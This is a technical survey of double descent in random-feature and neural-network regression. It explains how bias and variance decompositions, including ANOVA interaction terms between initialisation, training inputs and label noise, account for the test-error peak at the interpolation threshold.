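f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(θᵢ·x / √d)

The input x has d coordinates and the sum runs over N features. Each θᵢ is a fixed random vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, u). The model is a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights aᵢ. Training uses ridge regression on m examples, which minimises the average of (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))² over those examples plus a penalty λ Σᵢ aᵢ², where λ sets its strength. As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary least squares, and if several choices of weights fit equally well, the solution is the one with the smallest norm, √(Σᵢ aᵢ²).

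The model represents the lazy regime, in which weights barely move from their random starting values θ₀. If the network's output is close to zero at the start, then after training

f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, taken at θ₀. Training therefore amounts to linear regression on these derivatives, which are random features because θ₀ is random. Drawing new vectors θᵢ in the simple model corresponds to training a network from a new random start. Batch order has no counterpart, because ridge regression has a single solution however one computes it.

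### Why the error peaks

The features of the training examples form a matrix Z with m rows and N columns, and an exact fit solves Za = y, where a is the vector of weights and y the vector of labels. When N = m, there is normally one solution, a = Z⁻¹y. But a large random square matrix is usually close to singular, so some combination of features is close to zero across the training set. If that combination has size s and the labels contain a component c that only it can fit, its weight must be c/s. When s is tiny, the weight is huge, and predictions are badly wrong on new inputs where the combination isn't small.

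Suppose two training examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the correct weights are (1, 0), so both labels should be 1. If the second label is 1.1 by mistake, the only exact fit has weights (−9, 10). For a new input with features (1, 0), the model predicts −9 instead of 1. Now suppose there is a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. Many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest norm has weights of about (0.50, 0.50, 0.095). The third feature's weight accounts for most of the mistake in the label. If that feature is 0 for the new input, the model predicts 0.5, an error of 0.5 instead of 10. Almost all of this error would occur even with correct labels, because the smallest-norm fit splits the weight between the first two features, which are nearly identical.

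The smallest norm can never increase when a feature is added, because the old solution is still available with a weight of zero on the new feature. It usually decreases, because the weight can spread over more features. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with ten points on a line. The fitted curve was visibly smoother with 4,000 random features than with 40, and the norm, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159. Gradient descent on such a model also reaches the smallest-norm solution without an explicit rule if all the trained weights start at zero.

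This mechanism is common ground. The disagreement was about whether the resulting error is bias or variance, and which source of randomness is responsible.

### Linear regression, where only the variance peaks

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, solved the case of linear regression on independent inputs of equal variance. The number of weights N equals the number of input coordinates, so the only random quantities are the training inputs and the label noise. They held the training inputs fixed and averaged over the noise. Let γ = N/m, let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and let r² be the squared norm of the true weights. For very large N and m,

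γ < 1: bias = 0, variance = σ²γ/(1 − γ)

γ > 1: bias = r²(1 − 1/γ), variance = σ²/(γ − 1)

With σ² = 1, the variance is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 1.1, and 1 at γ = 2. The bias has no peak. Above the threshold, the smallest-norm solution can use only the m directions, out of N, that the training inputs span. On average it recovers a share m/N of the squared norm and loses the rest, so the bias is zero at the threshold and keeps growing as γ increases. Yang and colleagues cite this work and a later paper as evidence that bias and variance can both peak, but in these formulas only the variance does.

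In this version of the model, the error is always lowest below the threshold. Hastie and colleagues got closer to the behaviour of networks by letting the target depend on some inputs left out of the model. Each added weight adds one of these inputs to the model. The part of the target that depends on the missing inputs acts as additional label noise, so the error peaks even when σ² = 0. They call this contribution misspecification variance. As the model grows, it captures more of the target, and bias and variance can both fall for a while beyond the threshold. The lowest error can then be on the over-parameterised side.

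They warn that the link to neural networks holds only in the lazy regime. Networks that learn their features might behave quite differently.

### Random features, where bias peaks too

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived an exact formula for the test error of random-feature regression when N, m and d all grow in fixed proportion. Their target is a linear function of strength F₁², plus a random nonlinear function of strength F⋆², and the label noise has variance τ². The test error approaches

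F₁² B + (τ² + F⋆²) V + F⋆²

B and V depend only on λ, the function σ and the ratios N/d and m/d. The formula can be interpreted to mean that at these sizes the model learns only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts like label noise, as the unseen inputs do in linear regression.

As λ goes to zero, B and V both become infinite at N = m, then decrease steadily as N grows further. For a linear target, the bias is F₁² B and the variance is τ² V, so the bias also peaks at N = m and causes a peak in test error even when the labels contain no noise. Simulations with noise-free labels closely matched the predicted curve. Mei and Montanari considered the noise-free peak important because many machine learning tasks have almost no label noise. They also found that choosing the best λ for each N removes the peak, so that the error only falls as the model grows.

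However, their definition of bias is unusual because they average the predictions over the label noise alone, keeping the training inputs and random features fixed.

### Variance that rises and then falls

Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance in real networks, redrawing the whole training set each time. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random into two halves and trained one network on each. If the two networks give outputs f₁(x) and f₂(x) for a test image, the estimated variance is

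½ ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖²

This is the usual sample variance for two observations, and it is correct on average. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.5. The outputs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) differ by (0.2, −0.2), so the estimated variance is 0.04. The squared errors are 0.18 and 0.50, and subtracting the variance from their mean of 0.34 leaves 0.30 for the bias.

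The halves have no images in common, unlike the overlapping bootstrap samples that Neal and colleagues used. However, each network trains on 25,000 images instead of 50,000. Yang and colleagues repeated the split three times, for a total of six networks at each width. To check the precision, they estimated bias and variance separately on two parts of the data. The estimates differed by 0.6 percent for bias and 3 percent for variance.

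Their main experiment used ResNet34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet18, trained on squared loss. The number of filters in the first group of layers ranged from 2 to 64, compared with 16 in the standard network. As the network widened, bias fell throughout, while variance rose and then fell. Variance was small compared with bias, so the test error decreased throughout. They found the same pattern with other architectures, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100, and with cross-entropy loss.

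A falling bias and a hump-shaped variance can add up to three kinds of error curve:

- If the bias is much larger, the error falls all the way. This was the most common result.
- If the bias dominates in small networks and the variance dominates around its peak, the error falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues saw this double descent when they added label noise, which increased the variance.
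- If the variance dominates from the start, the error rises and then falls. This happened with cross-entropy loss and training sets of 10,000 images.

This explains why the peak in test error appears in some experiments but not others, and why label noise makes it easier to find. It doesn't explain the hump in variance, which Yang and colleagues call the main unexplained mystery. They suspected that regularisation reduces the variance in large models. Their estimate also can't separate the sources of variance, because two separately trained networks normally differ in starting weights and batch order as well as in data, and the formula combines the effects of all three.

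They did prove that the hump occurs in one solvable case, a random-feature model with no nonlinearity, a linear target and no label noise. They let the number of examples grow much faster than d, and averaged over both the training set and the random first layer. Write φ = N/d. With almost no ridge penalty and φ at most 1,

error = 1 − φ, bias = (1 − φ)², variance = φ(1 − φ)

This is because the first layer passes on only N random directions out of d, so with unlimited data the model learns the projection of the true weights onto those directions. On average, this projection is φ times the true weights, which gives the bias. A single projection misses a share 1 − φ of their squared norm. The variance is largest at φ = ½, where it makes up half of the error.

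All of the variance in this example must come from the random first layer, since the data are unlimited and free of noise. The model also never reaches an interpolation threshold, because there are always far more data points than features. So a hump in the variance is not necessarily the peak that occurs at the threshold, and a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

### Label noise and initialisation

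In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) returned to the nonlinear random-feature model and split its variance into three parts. Write ε for the label noise, Θ for the random features and X for the training inputs. They averaged over the three in that order:

1. Noise variance is the variance of f over ε with Θ and X fixed, averaged over Θ and X.
2. Initialisation variance is the variance over Θ, with X fixed, of the prediction already averaged over ε. They then average this over X.
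3. Sampling variance is the variance over X of the prediction already averaged over ε and Θ.

The bias is the squared difference between the target and the average prediction over all three. In this scheme, "sampling" means only the choice of training inputs, whereas Neal's sampling variance also includes label noise.

To calculate these terms, they had to average expressions containing the inverse of a large random matrix. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which involves writing the inverse as an integral over n copies of the system, solving the problem for whole numbers n, and then letting n go to zero. Nobody had proved that the last step is valid here, so the result is not a theorem, but direct numerical calculations with d = 200 agreed closely with the formulas.

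As λ goes to zero, the noise variance and the initialisation variance both become infinite at N = m. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite, with a kink at N = m, and are constant beyond it. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that label noise and initialisation cause the entire peak and all of the improvement beyond it. As the number of features N increases, the initialisation variance falls towards zero in proportion to 1/N, as Geiger and colleagues had predicted for networks with one hidden layer, while some noise variance remains.

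Their explanation is that, at the threshold, the model overfits both the random error in the labels and an error introduced by the nonlinearity of the features. The second error acts like noise in a linear fit and changes with every draw of Θ. Adding features averages out both errors.

They tested this account by averaging K models that share a training set but have different random features. Averaging divides the initialisation variance by K, as expected, and also removes part of the noise variance. With infinitely many models, the peak disappears, and the error beyond the threshold stays constant at the level a single model reaches with infinitely many features. In the case they plotted, this infinite ensemble with almost no ridge penalty also did better than a single model with the optimal penalty.

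Finally, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks to separate CIFAR-10 images into two groups, after reducing each image to ten numbers. Multiplying the network's output by a factor α makes the weights move less during training, so a large α brings the network closer to the lazy regime. With α = 100, the error of a 20-network average was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the theory. With α = 10, it dipped near the threshold and then rose as the networks grew. The flat curve seems specific to lazy training, and they suggest that feature learning causes the dip.

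### What fixing the inputs explains, and what it does not

Part of the conflict comes from definitions. Fixing the training inputs moves their contribution from variance to bias, just as fixing the seed does:

average bias with fixed inputs = bias with redrawn inputs + variance, across input sets, of the noise-averaged prediction

The last term can't be negative, so fixing the inputs never lowers the average bias. One section of Yang and colleagues' paper mistakenly states the reverse. Near the threshold, the fitted weights are huge, and their errors point in different directions for different training sets. Averaging over training sets largely cancels these errors, but they stay in the bias if the inputs are fixed. Yang and colleagues used this difference to explain why their bias only falls while Mei and Montanari's peaks.

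Fixing the inputs can't be the whole explanation for the peak in the bias, because Hastie and colleagues fixed them too and their bias has no peak. In their basic model, noise-free labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, so fitting them doesn't require very large weights. Random nonlinear features can't represent the target exactly. The part they miss depends only on the inputs and the features, so when both are fixed, averaging over label noise leaves it in the bias.

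d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore pointed to the features instead. They argued that the bias of Mei and Montanari includes initialisation variance, and that only this part of it becomes infinite. But Mei and Montanari had fixed both the inputs and the features, and redrawing either could move some of the peak from bias to variance.

The order of averaging doesn't show which of the two is responsible. All the models in an ensemble share the same noisy labels, so averaging the models can't remove an effect of the labels alone. But it does remove the infinite part of what d'Ascoli and colleagues call noise variance, so that part must depend on the labels and the features jointly. It counts as noise variance only because they averaged over the label noise first. Similarly, any variance that the features and the inputs cause jointly counts as initialisation variance. If d'Ascoli and colleagues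 had averaged over the inputs before the features, it would have counted as sampling variance, and the data might have seemed to cause the peak. By mid-2020, it was still unclear how much of the peak each source would produce by itself.

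## Late 2020: a decomposition that does not depend on the order of averaging

In autumn 2020, two pairs of researchers independently answered the question by giving a separate term to the variance that two sources produce jointly, instead of assigning it to one of them. The method comes from the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which statisticians use to split up the variation in an experiment with several factors.

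### Two small tables

Suppose that only two random starts and two training sets exist, and that every combination is equally likely. The four trained networks make these predictions for one test input:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Start 2 | −1 | 1 |

The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Averaging first over the starts, as Neal and colleagues did when they applied the law of total variance, gives 0 for each training set, so the sampling variance is 0 and the whole variance counts as "due to optimisation". Averaging first over the training sets gives 0 for each start, so the optimisation variance is 0 and the whole variance counts as "due to sampling".

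Both calculations are correct, but neither label describes the table. Knowing only the start or only the training set doesn't help to predict the output, but the two together determine it exactly. Each main effect, the variance that one source explains by itself, is therefore 0, and the interaction variance is 1.

Most cases are mixed, as in this table:

| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
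| Start 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Start 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 1 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The averages for the two starts are 2 and 0, so their variance is 1, and the same holds for the two training sets. Each main effect is therefore 1, and the remaining 1 is the interaction. The law of total variance gives 2 for optimisation and 1 for sampling, or the reverse, because it always adds the interaction to the main effect of the source that one averages over first.

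Two sources interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here, switching from start 2 to start 1 raises the prediction by 4 on training set 1 but doesn't change it on training set 2. To measure the interaction, an experimenter has to train every start on every training set. Using new starts for each training set gives the two terms of one ordering, but can't separate the main effect of the start from the interaction.

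### The subset-sum rule

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derived the split from a single requirement. For any group S of random sources, let v(S) be the variance that the group explains. To find it, one averages the prediction over all sources outside the group, takes the variance of the result, and averages that over test inputs:

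v(S) = Eₓ Var(E[f(x) | S])

The subset-sum rule requires v(S) to equal the sum of all variance terms that involve only members of S. With P for the initial weights and D for the data, the rule gives three equations:

v(P) = V_P

v(D) = V_D

v(P, D) = V_P + V_D + V_PD

P and D are the only sources, so v(P, D) is the total variance. The interaction is therefore

V_PD = Var(f) − V_P − V_D

where Var(f) is again an average over test inputs. The order of the sources plays no role in this calculation. With more sources, there is one equation for each possible group and one unknown for each group, so one can solve for single sources first, then pairs, and so on. The solution is unique.

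To interpret the terms as shares of the variance, one also needs to know that they are never negative. Adlam and Pennington prove this by drawing a second, independent copy of each source, P′ and D′. For two sources the interaction is

V_PD = ¼ E[(f(P, D) − f(P′, D) − f(P, D′) + f(P′, D′))²]

which can't be negative because it is an average of squares. The expression inside the square measures how much the effect of changing the start depends on the training set. In both tables above, it is 4 or −4 if the two starts differ and the two training sets differ, and 0 otherwise. Two random draws differ in both respects a quarter of the time, so the formula gives ¼ × ¼ × 16 = 1 for each table.

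The proof requires the sources to be independent. If two sources always took the same value, each would explain the whole variance, and the interaction would be negative. Initial weights and training data usually meet this requirement because programs draw the weights without using the data. Statisticians call the resulting decomposition functional ANOVA, and Adlam and Pennington trace it to a 1981 paper by Bradley Efron and Charles Stein.

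### Three sources

The data have two random parts, the training inputs X and the label noise ε. Together with P, this makes three sources and seven terms. The main effects are v(P), v(X) and v(ε). Applying the rule to each pair gives

V_PX = v(P, X) − v(P) − v(X)

V_Pε = v(P, ε) − v(P) − v(ε)

V_Xε = v(X, ε) − v(X) − v(ε)

For all three sources together, v(P, X, ε) is the total variance and contains all seven terms. Subtracting the three pairs removes each two-way interaction once and each main effect twice. One removal of each main effect is too many, so one adds the main effects back:

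V_PXε = v(P, X, ε) − v(P, X) − v(P, ε) − v(X, ε) + v(P) + v(X) + v(ε)

Adlam and Pennington's printed formulas for V_Pε and V_PXε have v(X, ε) where v(P, ε) belongs. The versions here follow from their rule.

A three-way interaction can exist without any of the other terms. Suppose each source is a fair coin worth 1 or −1, and the prediction is the product of the three. Even if we know two of the coins, the expected prediction is still 0, so the other six terms are 0. The prediction has a variance of 1, all of which comes from the three-way interaction, so V_PXε = 1.

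The two-source terms are sums of these. The main effect of the data, V_D, is V_X + V_ε + V_Xε, and the interaction V_PD is V_PX + V_Pε + V_PXε.

### The theorem for random features

Adlam and Pennington calculated all seven terms for random-feature regression, in the limit where the number of features N, the number of examples m and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function of strength 1, and the label noise has variance σ². Adlam and Pennington used random matrix theory, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues had studied nearly the same model with the replica method.

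Their solution involves an m-by-m matrix K. Each entry measures how similar two training examples are according to the random features, and the ridge penalty is added on the diagonal. Let τ₁ be the average diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Let τ₂ be the same average after multiplying K⁻¹ by the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by d. The bias is

B = (τ₂/τ₁)²

and the variance terms are combinations of τ₁, τ₂ and their derivatives with respect to the ridge penalty.

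Two of the terms, V_ε and V_Pε, are zero. The effect of a label error on predictions depends on the input it belongs to, and for fixed errors these effects cancel when averaged over the training inputs. In a linear model with symmetric inputs, for example, reversing the sign of every training input reverses the effect of each label error on the prediction. Label noise therefore contributes to the variance only through its interactions with the inputs.

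As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the formulas become much simpler. The average prediction is then 1 − b times the target, where b lies between 0 and 1 and solves

b × min(N, m)/d = (1 − b)(b + r − 1)

The number r measures how nonlinear the features are. If h is the nonlinear function and g is a standard normal variable, r = E[h(g)²]/(E[g h(g)])². It equals 1 for a linear function and about 1.07 for the S-shaped function tanh. The bias is b². For models below the interpolation threshold, where N < m,

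V_X + V_PX = b N/(m − N)

V_Xε + V_PXε = σ² N/(m − N)

and for larger models

V_P + V_PX = b m/(N − m)

V_PXε = σ² m/(N − m)

All four expressions become infinite at N = m. But Adlam and Pennington prove that V_P, V_X and V_Xε stay finite there, so only V_PX and V_PXε diverge. Both involve the initial weights and the training inputs.

The equation for b contains only the smaller of N and m, so the bias falls as N grows until N = m and is constant from then on. V_X and V_Xε are also constant beyond this threshold, so all further improvement comes from the terms that involve P, which eventually fall in proportion to 1/N.

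For example, with d = m and r = 1.5, the bias is 0.5 when N is half of m, and 0.25 for every N from m upwards. The sum V_P + V_PX is 5 at N = 1.1m, 0.5 at 2m and 0.05 at 11m. With σ² = 0.1, V_PXε adds 1, 0.1 and 0.01 at these sizes. So there is a peak without label noise, and label noise makes it higher.

How much higher depends on b. Near the threshold, the ratio of V_PXε to V_PX is about σ²/b, so label noise matters most when the model would otherwise fit the target well. The case that Adlam and Pennington plotted has tanh features, 16 training examples per input dimension, and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise. Here b is about 0.005 and σ² is 0.01, so label noise accounts for about two thirds of the peak. This is consistent with the higher peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found after adding label noise.

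Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it may seem. If a wide random network with one hidden layer generates the labels, the nonlinear part of its function acts like label noise, as in Mei and Montanari's formula. Attributing its effect to ε is then imprecise, because the nonlinear part is a fixed function of the inputs and cannot vary while they stay the same.

Adlam and Pennington also solved a version in which both layers train in the lazy regime. This model has N(d + 1) weights, so at N = m it is far beyond the interpolation threshold. Earlier work had found a second, finite hump in the test error near that point. In their decomposition, V_P, V_PX and V_PXε all peak slightly below N = m, but none diverges. Here a main effect, V_P, does contribute to the hump, so even unlimited bagging would leave part of it.

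### The earlier accounts in these terms

Each earlier definition is a sum of symmetric terms. The table leaves out V_ε and V_Pε, which are zero in random-feature regression.

| Account | Name of the quantity | Symmetric terms | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | Bias | B + V_P + V_X + V_PX | Diverges |
| Mei and Montanari | Variance | V_Xε + V_PXε | Diverges |
| Neal and colleagues | Variance due to optimisation | V_P + V_PX + V_PXε | Diverges |
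| Neal and colleagues | Variance due to sampling | V_X + V_Xε | Finite |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Noise variance | V_Xε + V_PXε | Diverges |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Initialisation variance | V_P + V_PX | Diverges |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Sampling variance | V_X | Finite |

Every quantity that diverges contains V_PX, V_PXε or both, and the two finite quantities contain neither. The disagreement between the earlier papers was over what to call the parts, and their formulas are consistent with one another.

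Mei and Montanari's bias term peaks even without label noise because it includes V_PX. This part disappears when one averages over the random features, as d'Ascoli and colleagues said, but also when one averages over the training inputs, so there was no reason to count it as initialisation variance rather than sampling variance. The divergent part of d'Ascoli and colleagues' noise variance is V_PXε, which involves all three sources.

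The table also helps to interpret the measurements by Neal and colleagues. Their sampling variance levelled off in wide networks, as V_X + V_Xε does in the theory, while their optimisation variance fell. Despite its name, optimisation variance would not necessarily disappear with better optimisation. The term still diverges in random-feature regression, even though the ridge regression is solved exactly.

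### The same result for an orthogonal first layer

In *What Causes the Test Error?*, Lin and Dobriban (2020) reached similar conclusions using different mathematics. They posted their paper first, but Adlam and Pennington had submitted theirs for publication earlier. The journal version of Lin and Dobriban's paper appeared in 2021.

Lin and Dobriban's main model has no nonlinearity. The first layer multiplies the input by a random N-by-d matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. This projects the input onto N random directions without stretching it, whereas a Gaussian matrix would stretch some directions and shrink others. Ridge regression then fits the second layer. They require N ≤ d because with N > d and perpendicular columns, the model would reduce to ordinary ridge regression on the inputs. To handle random orthogonal matrices, they used results from research on wireless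 communication. The simpler model let them prove their results without assuming Gaussian inputs. The input coordinates only have to be independent, with equal variance and not too many extreme values.

Their running example has 0.8 features per input dimension and noise with standard deviation 0.3, compared with a signal strength of 1. The error peaks at about 1.25 input dimensions per training example, where there are 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 features per example. At that point, their formulas give the following values for a small ridge penalty and for the best one:

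| Term | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.3625 (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| V_P | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| V_X | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| V_Xε | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| V_PX | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| V_PXε | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Total, without noise in the test labels | 1.55 | 0.56 |

With the small penalty, V_PX makes up more than half of the variance. As λ goes to zero, V_PX and V_PXε go to infinity while the other terms stay finite, as in Adlam and Pennington's theorem.

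These numbers also show how much the order of averaging can matter. With three sources, there are six possible orders. Averaging over label noise, then initial weights, then inputs, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did, attributes 0.92 to initialisation and 0.14 to sampling. Swapping the last two steps attributes 0.13 to initialisation and 0.94 to sampling, because the large interaction between the two is now counted under sampling.

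The best penalty depends on how much of the target the model misses and on the label noise:

λ* = (d/m)(1 − N/d + σ²/α²)

where α² is the strength of the signal. In the example, this is 1.25 × (0.2 + 0.09) = 0.3625. Compared with the small penalty, V_PX falls by a factor of almost 14 and V_PXε by more than 20, while V_X falls by less than a third. The bias becomes four times as large, but the total error still drops by almost two thirds. Lin and Dobriban proved that with the best penalty at every size, the error never rises as N grows, so the peak disappears.

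Even after tuning removes the peak at the threshold, the variance can still rise and then fall. In the example, with the best penalty at each size, it is largest at N = 0.87d. Yang and colleagues had left this hump largely unexplained, and Lin and Dobriban proved that it occurs for a broad range of settings in their model.

Lin and Dobriban extended the model to nonlinear features, but there they derived only the total bias and variance, not the separate terms. Their theorems also assume that the input coordinates are uncorrelated, so they simulated correlated inputs. With moderate correlation (0.5 between neighbouring coordinates), the interaction V_PX was again the largest term near the threshold. With strong correlation (0.9) and a smaller ridge penalty, two other interactions, V_Xε and V_PXε, were the largest. They suspect that correlation changes the effective signal-to-noise ratio.

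They also tested the linear model on data from 21,263 superconductors, using 81 features to predict the temperature at which each material becomes superconducting. For each setting, they drew 50 training sets and 50 random projections and fitted a model to each of the 2,500 combinations. With about 16 projected features, a small penalty and fewer than 100 examples, the main effect of the training set was large and that of the projection was small. The remainder, which combines the interaction with any effect of measurement noise, was also large, and the two orders of averaging gave different impressions of which source mattered. This is evidence that large interactions can occur with real data. But the model was still linear, with an untrained first layer, so the experiment doesn't show how large they are in ordinary networks.

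### What the theorems assume

The divergence appears when N, m and d go to infinity in fixed proportion and the ridge penalty then goes to zero. With a fixed positive penalty the peak is finite, as in the table above. The calculations also assume independent input coordinates, unlike those of photographs and text. The simulations with correlated inputs show that the balance between the terms can change.

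The more important restriction is that the first layer is never trained. In a network that learns features, the trained hidden layer depends on both the starting weights and the data, so the two sources can also interact in a way the theorems don't cover.

They don't cover batch order either, because it has no effect on a ridge solution. The subset-sum rule can include batch order as a fourth source, which would give 15 terms, but finding their sizes would require experiments or a different theory.

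### What it means for an interaction to cause the peak

Adlam and Pennington write that the interaction between sampling and initialisation causes the divergence. In their model, therefore, neither source explains an infinite variance by itself, and averaging predictions over enough independent draws of either one removes the peak.

An experimenter still cannot remove the peak by fixing the seed. Even if everyone uses the same random features, the model's predictions vary enormously between training sets when the number of features N is close to the number of examples m. The interaction variance now counts as sampling variance, because sampling is the only source left. In the first table of this section, someone who always uses start 1 still gets 1 on one training set and −1 on the other.

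The peak does not require random initialisation either. The linear regression of Hastie and colleagues has no random features, yet its variance diverges at the threshold if the labels contain noise. The symmetric decomposition assigns that divergence to V_Xε, the interaction between inputs and label noise. This term stays finite in random-feature regression because one also averages over the features, so which interaction diverges depends on what is random in the model.

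The decomposition attributes variance to sources but doesn't describe a mechanism. Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the interaction terms are so large. They observe that these terms are the most sensitive to too little regularisation, but call this explanation somewhat circular, because that sensitivity is why the terms diverge. A more concrete explanation is that the feature matrix is nearly singular near N = m, which gives some combination of features a huge weight. Which combination this is depends jointly on the features and the inputs. Redrawing either one changes the combination, so the resulting errors point in a different direction and largely cancel when averaged. A ridge penalty prevents the huge weights, so it can shrink the interaction while both sources stay as random as before.

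One can also question whether the first layer should count as a source of variance. Lin and Dobriban discuss a 2020 paper in which Rocks and Mehta argue for keeping the choice of features separate from the sampling of the data. Rocks and Mehta calculate the variance over training sets for fixed features and then average it over features, which places V_P in the bias and the interactions in the variance from the data. Lin and Dobriban reply that their own terms contain this decomposition as a special case, and that keeping the interaction separate helps explain why ensembles work.

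Another of their results shows how much the attribution depends on how the model is described. With the best ridge penalty, their two-layer model has the same bias, total variance and error as a model that has no first layer and is trained on noisier labels. In the example above, the label noise variance would have to rise from 0.09 to about 0.45 for the two to match. The second model has no random initial weights, so its variance comes only from the inputs and label noise.

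## Since 2020: averaging retrained networks as a test of the explanation

If the peak in test error comes from an interaction between the starting weights and the training data, averaging over either source should flatten it. Averaging over starting weights is easy to test on real networks because it only requires computing time to retrain with new seeds, but fresh training sets from the same population seldom exist, so averaging over the data is harder to test.

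### What averaging does to each term

Suppose an experimenter draws k_P sets of starting weights and k_D independent training sets, trains a network on every combination, and averages all the predictions. Write a single prediction as

f(P, D) = f̄ + a(P) + b(D) + c(P, D)

f̄ is the average over all starts and training sets, a(P) is the amount that start P adds to it, averaged over training sets, b(D) is the amount that training set D adds, averaged over starts, and c(P, D) is the remainder. The variances of a, b and c are V_P, V_D and V_PD.

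Averaging k_P independent values of a divides their variance by k_P, and averaging k_D values of b divides theirs by k_D. The remainder takes k_P × k_D values. Many of these share a start or a training set, so they aren't independent. They are uncorrelated, though, because c averages to zero over the starts for any fixed training set, and over the training sets for any fixed start. Its variance therefore falls by the full factor:

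variance of the average = V_P/k_P + V_D/k_D + V_PD/(k_P k_D)

The bias doesn't change, because f̄ is the same as before. Adlam and Pennington give the same result for three sources of variance. Terms that involve only the inputs and label noise shrink by a factor of k_D, and those that also involve the starting weights shrink by a factor of k_P k_D.

For example, let V_P = 1, V_D = 1 and V_PD = 10:

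| Starts | Training sets | Networks | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

Averaging networks trained from ten random initialisations on one training set removes more than four fifths of the variance, although initialisation by itself explains only a twelfth of it. The drop doesn't show that initialisation causes most of the variance, because averaging over ten training sets with a single initialisation would give the same drop. An ensemble over seeds removes both V_P, the variance from initialisation alone, and V_PD, the variance from its interaction with the training data, so it can't be used to measure them separately.

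The last two rows show that it matters how one divides a fixed number of networks. If K = k_P k_D is fixed, the interaction contributes V_PD/K however one splits K, so only the main effects count. Their sum is smallest when

k_D/k_P = V_D/V_P

This rule, from Adlam and Pennington, gives equal numbers of starts and training sets in the example. If V_D were 4, it would give 5 starts and 20 training sets, which leaves a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for ten of each. In random-feature regression, V_P shrinks in wide models while V_D levels off, so adding starts helps more at small widths and adding training sets helps more at large ones. Adlam and Pennington's simulations, with 16,384 training examples, confirmed that either kind of averaging lowers the peak. However, the rule accounts only for the number of networks trained. Someone with 20 independent training sets could also pool them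 and train on all the data.

Ordinary bagging only approximates averaging over k_D independent training sets, and even an average over infinitely many resamples depends on the original sample. Each resample also has fewer distinct examples than the original sample, so a smaller model can fit it exactly.

In *Ensembling over Classifiers*, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared bootstrap estimates of bias and variance with estimates from separate training sets. They split CIFAR-10 into either 50 sets of 1,000 images or 20 sets of 2,500. The bootstrap underestimated variance and overestimated bias. Varying only the seed on one training set gave larger errors in the same directions.

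### Several solutions instead of one

Geiger and colleagues had already flattened the peak with a 20-network average on MNIST. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, did so with a larger network, but their reasoning was Bayesian rather than about variance. In Bayesian statistics, one averages the predictions of all settings of the weights instead of picking one. Each setting is weighted by its plausibility given the data and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. Wilson and Izmailov argued that with a reasonable prior, this average should keep improving as the model becomes more flexible, so there should be no double descent.

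No one can compute the full average for a deep network, so "Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" (2020) compares two approximations. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in one training run, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. MultiSWAG repeats this from several independent starts and averages all the predictions. The experiment used ResNet-18s of varying width, trained on CIFAR-100 once with the original labels and once with 20 percent of the labels reshuffled.

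Networks from ordinary training showed double descent, most clearly with the reshuffled labels. SWAG reduced the peak, and MultiSWAG removed it in both classification error and cross-entropy. The error fell steadily as the number of independent runs increased. This fits the variance account well, because SWAG averages networks near one solution, which still depends mostly on the starting weights, while MultiSWAG also averages over different starts.

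### Fixed noisy labels, eight seeds

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) attributes the peak in solvable models to diverging variance but calls a complete theory for deep networks elusive. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026), published the same month, presents a test designed to isolate what a single trained network loses compared with a Bayesian average.

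They first derive an upper bound on a network's expected cross-entropy, beyond the unavoidable noise. It has four terms:

- The change in expected loss when the true rule generates the data instead of the closest rule that the network can represent.
- The worst-case cost of learning from limited data, even for the best possible predictor.
- The additional cost of the chosen prior.
- The worst-case extra cost of using one trained network instead of the Bayesian average.

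The second term can't decrease as the network grows, because a larger network can represent every rule that a smaller one can. It therefore can't explain the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the fourth term did.

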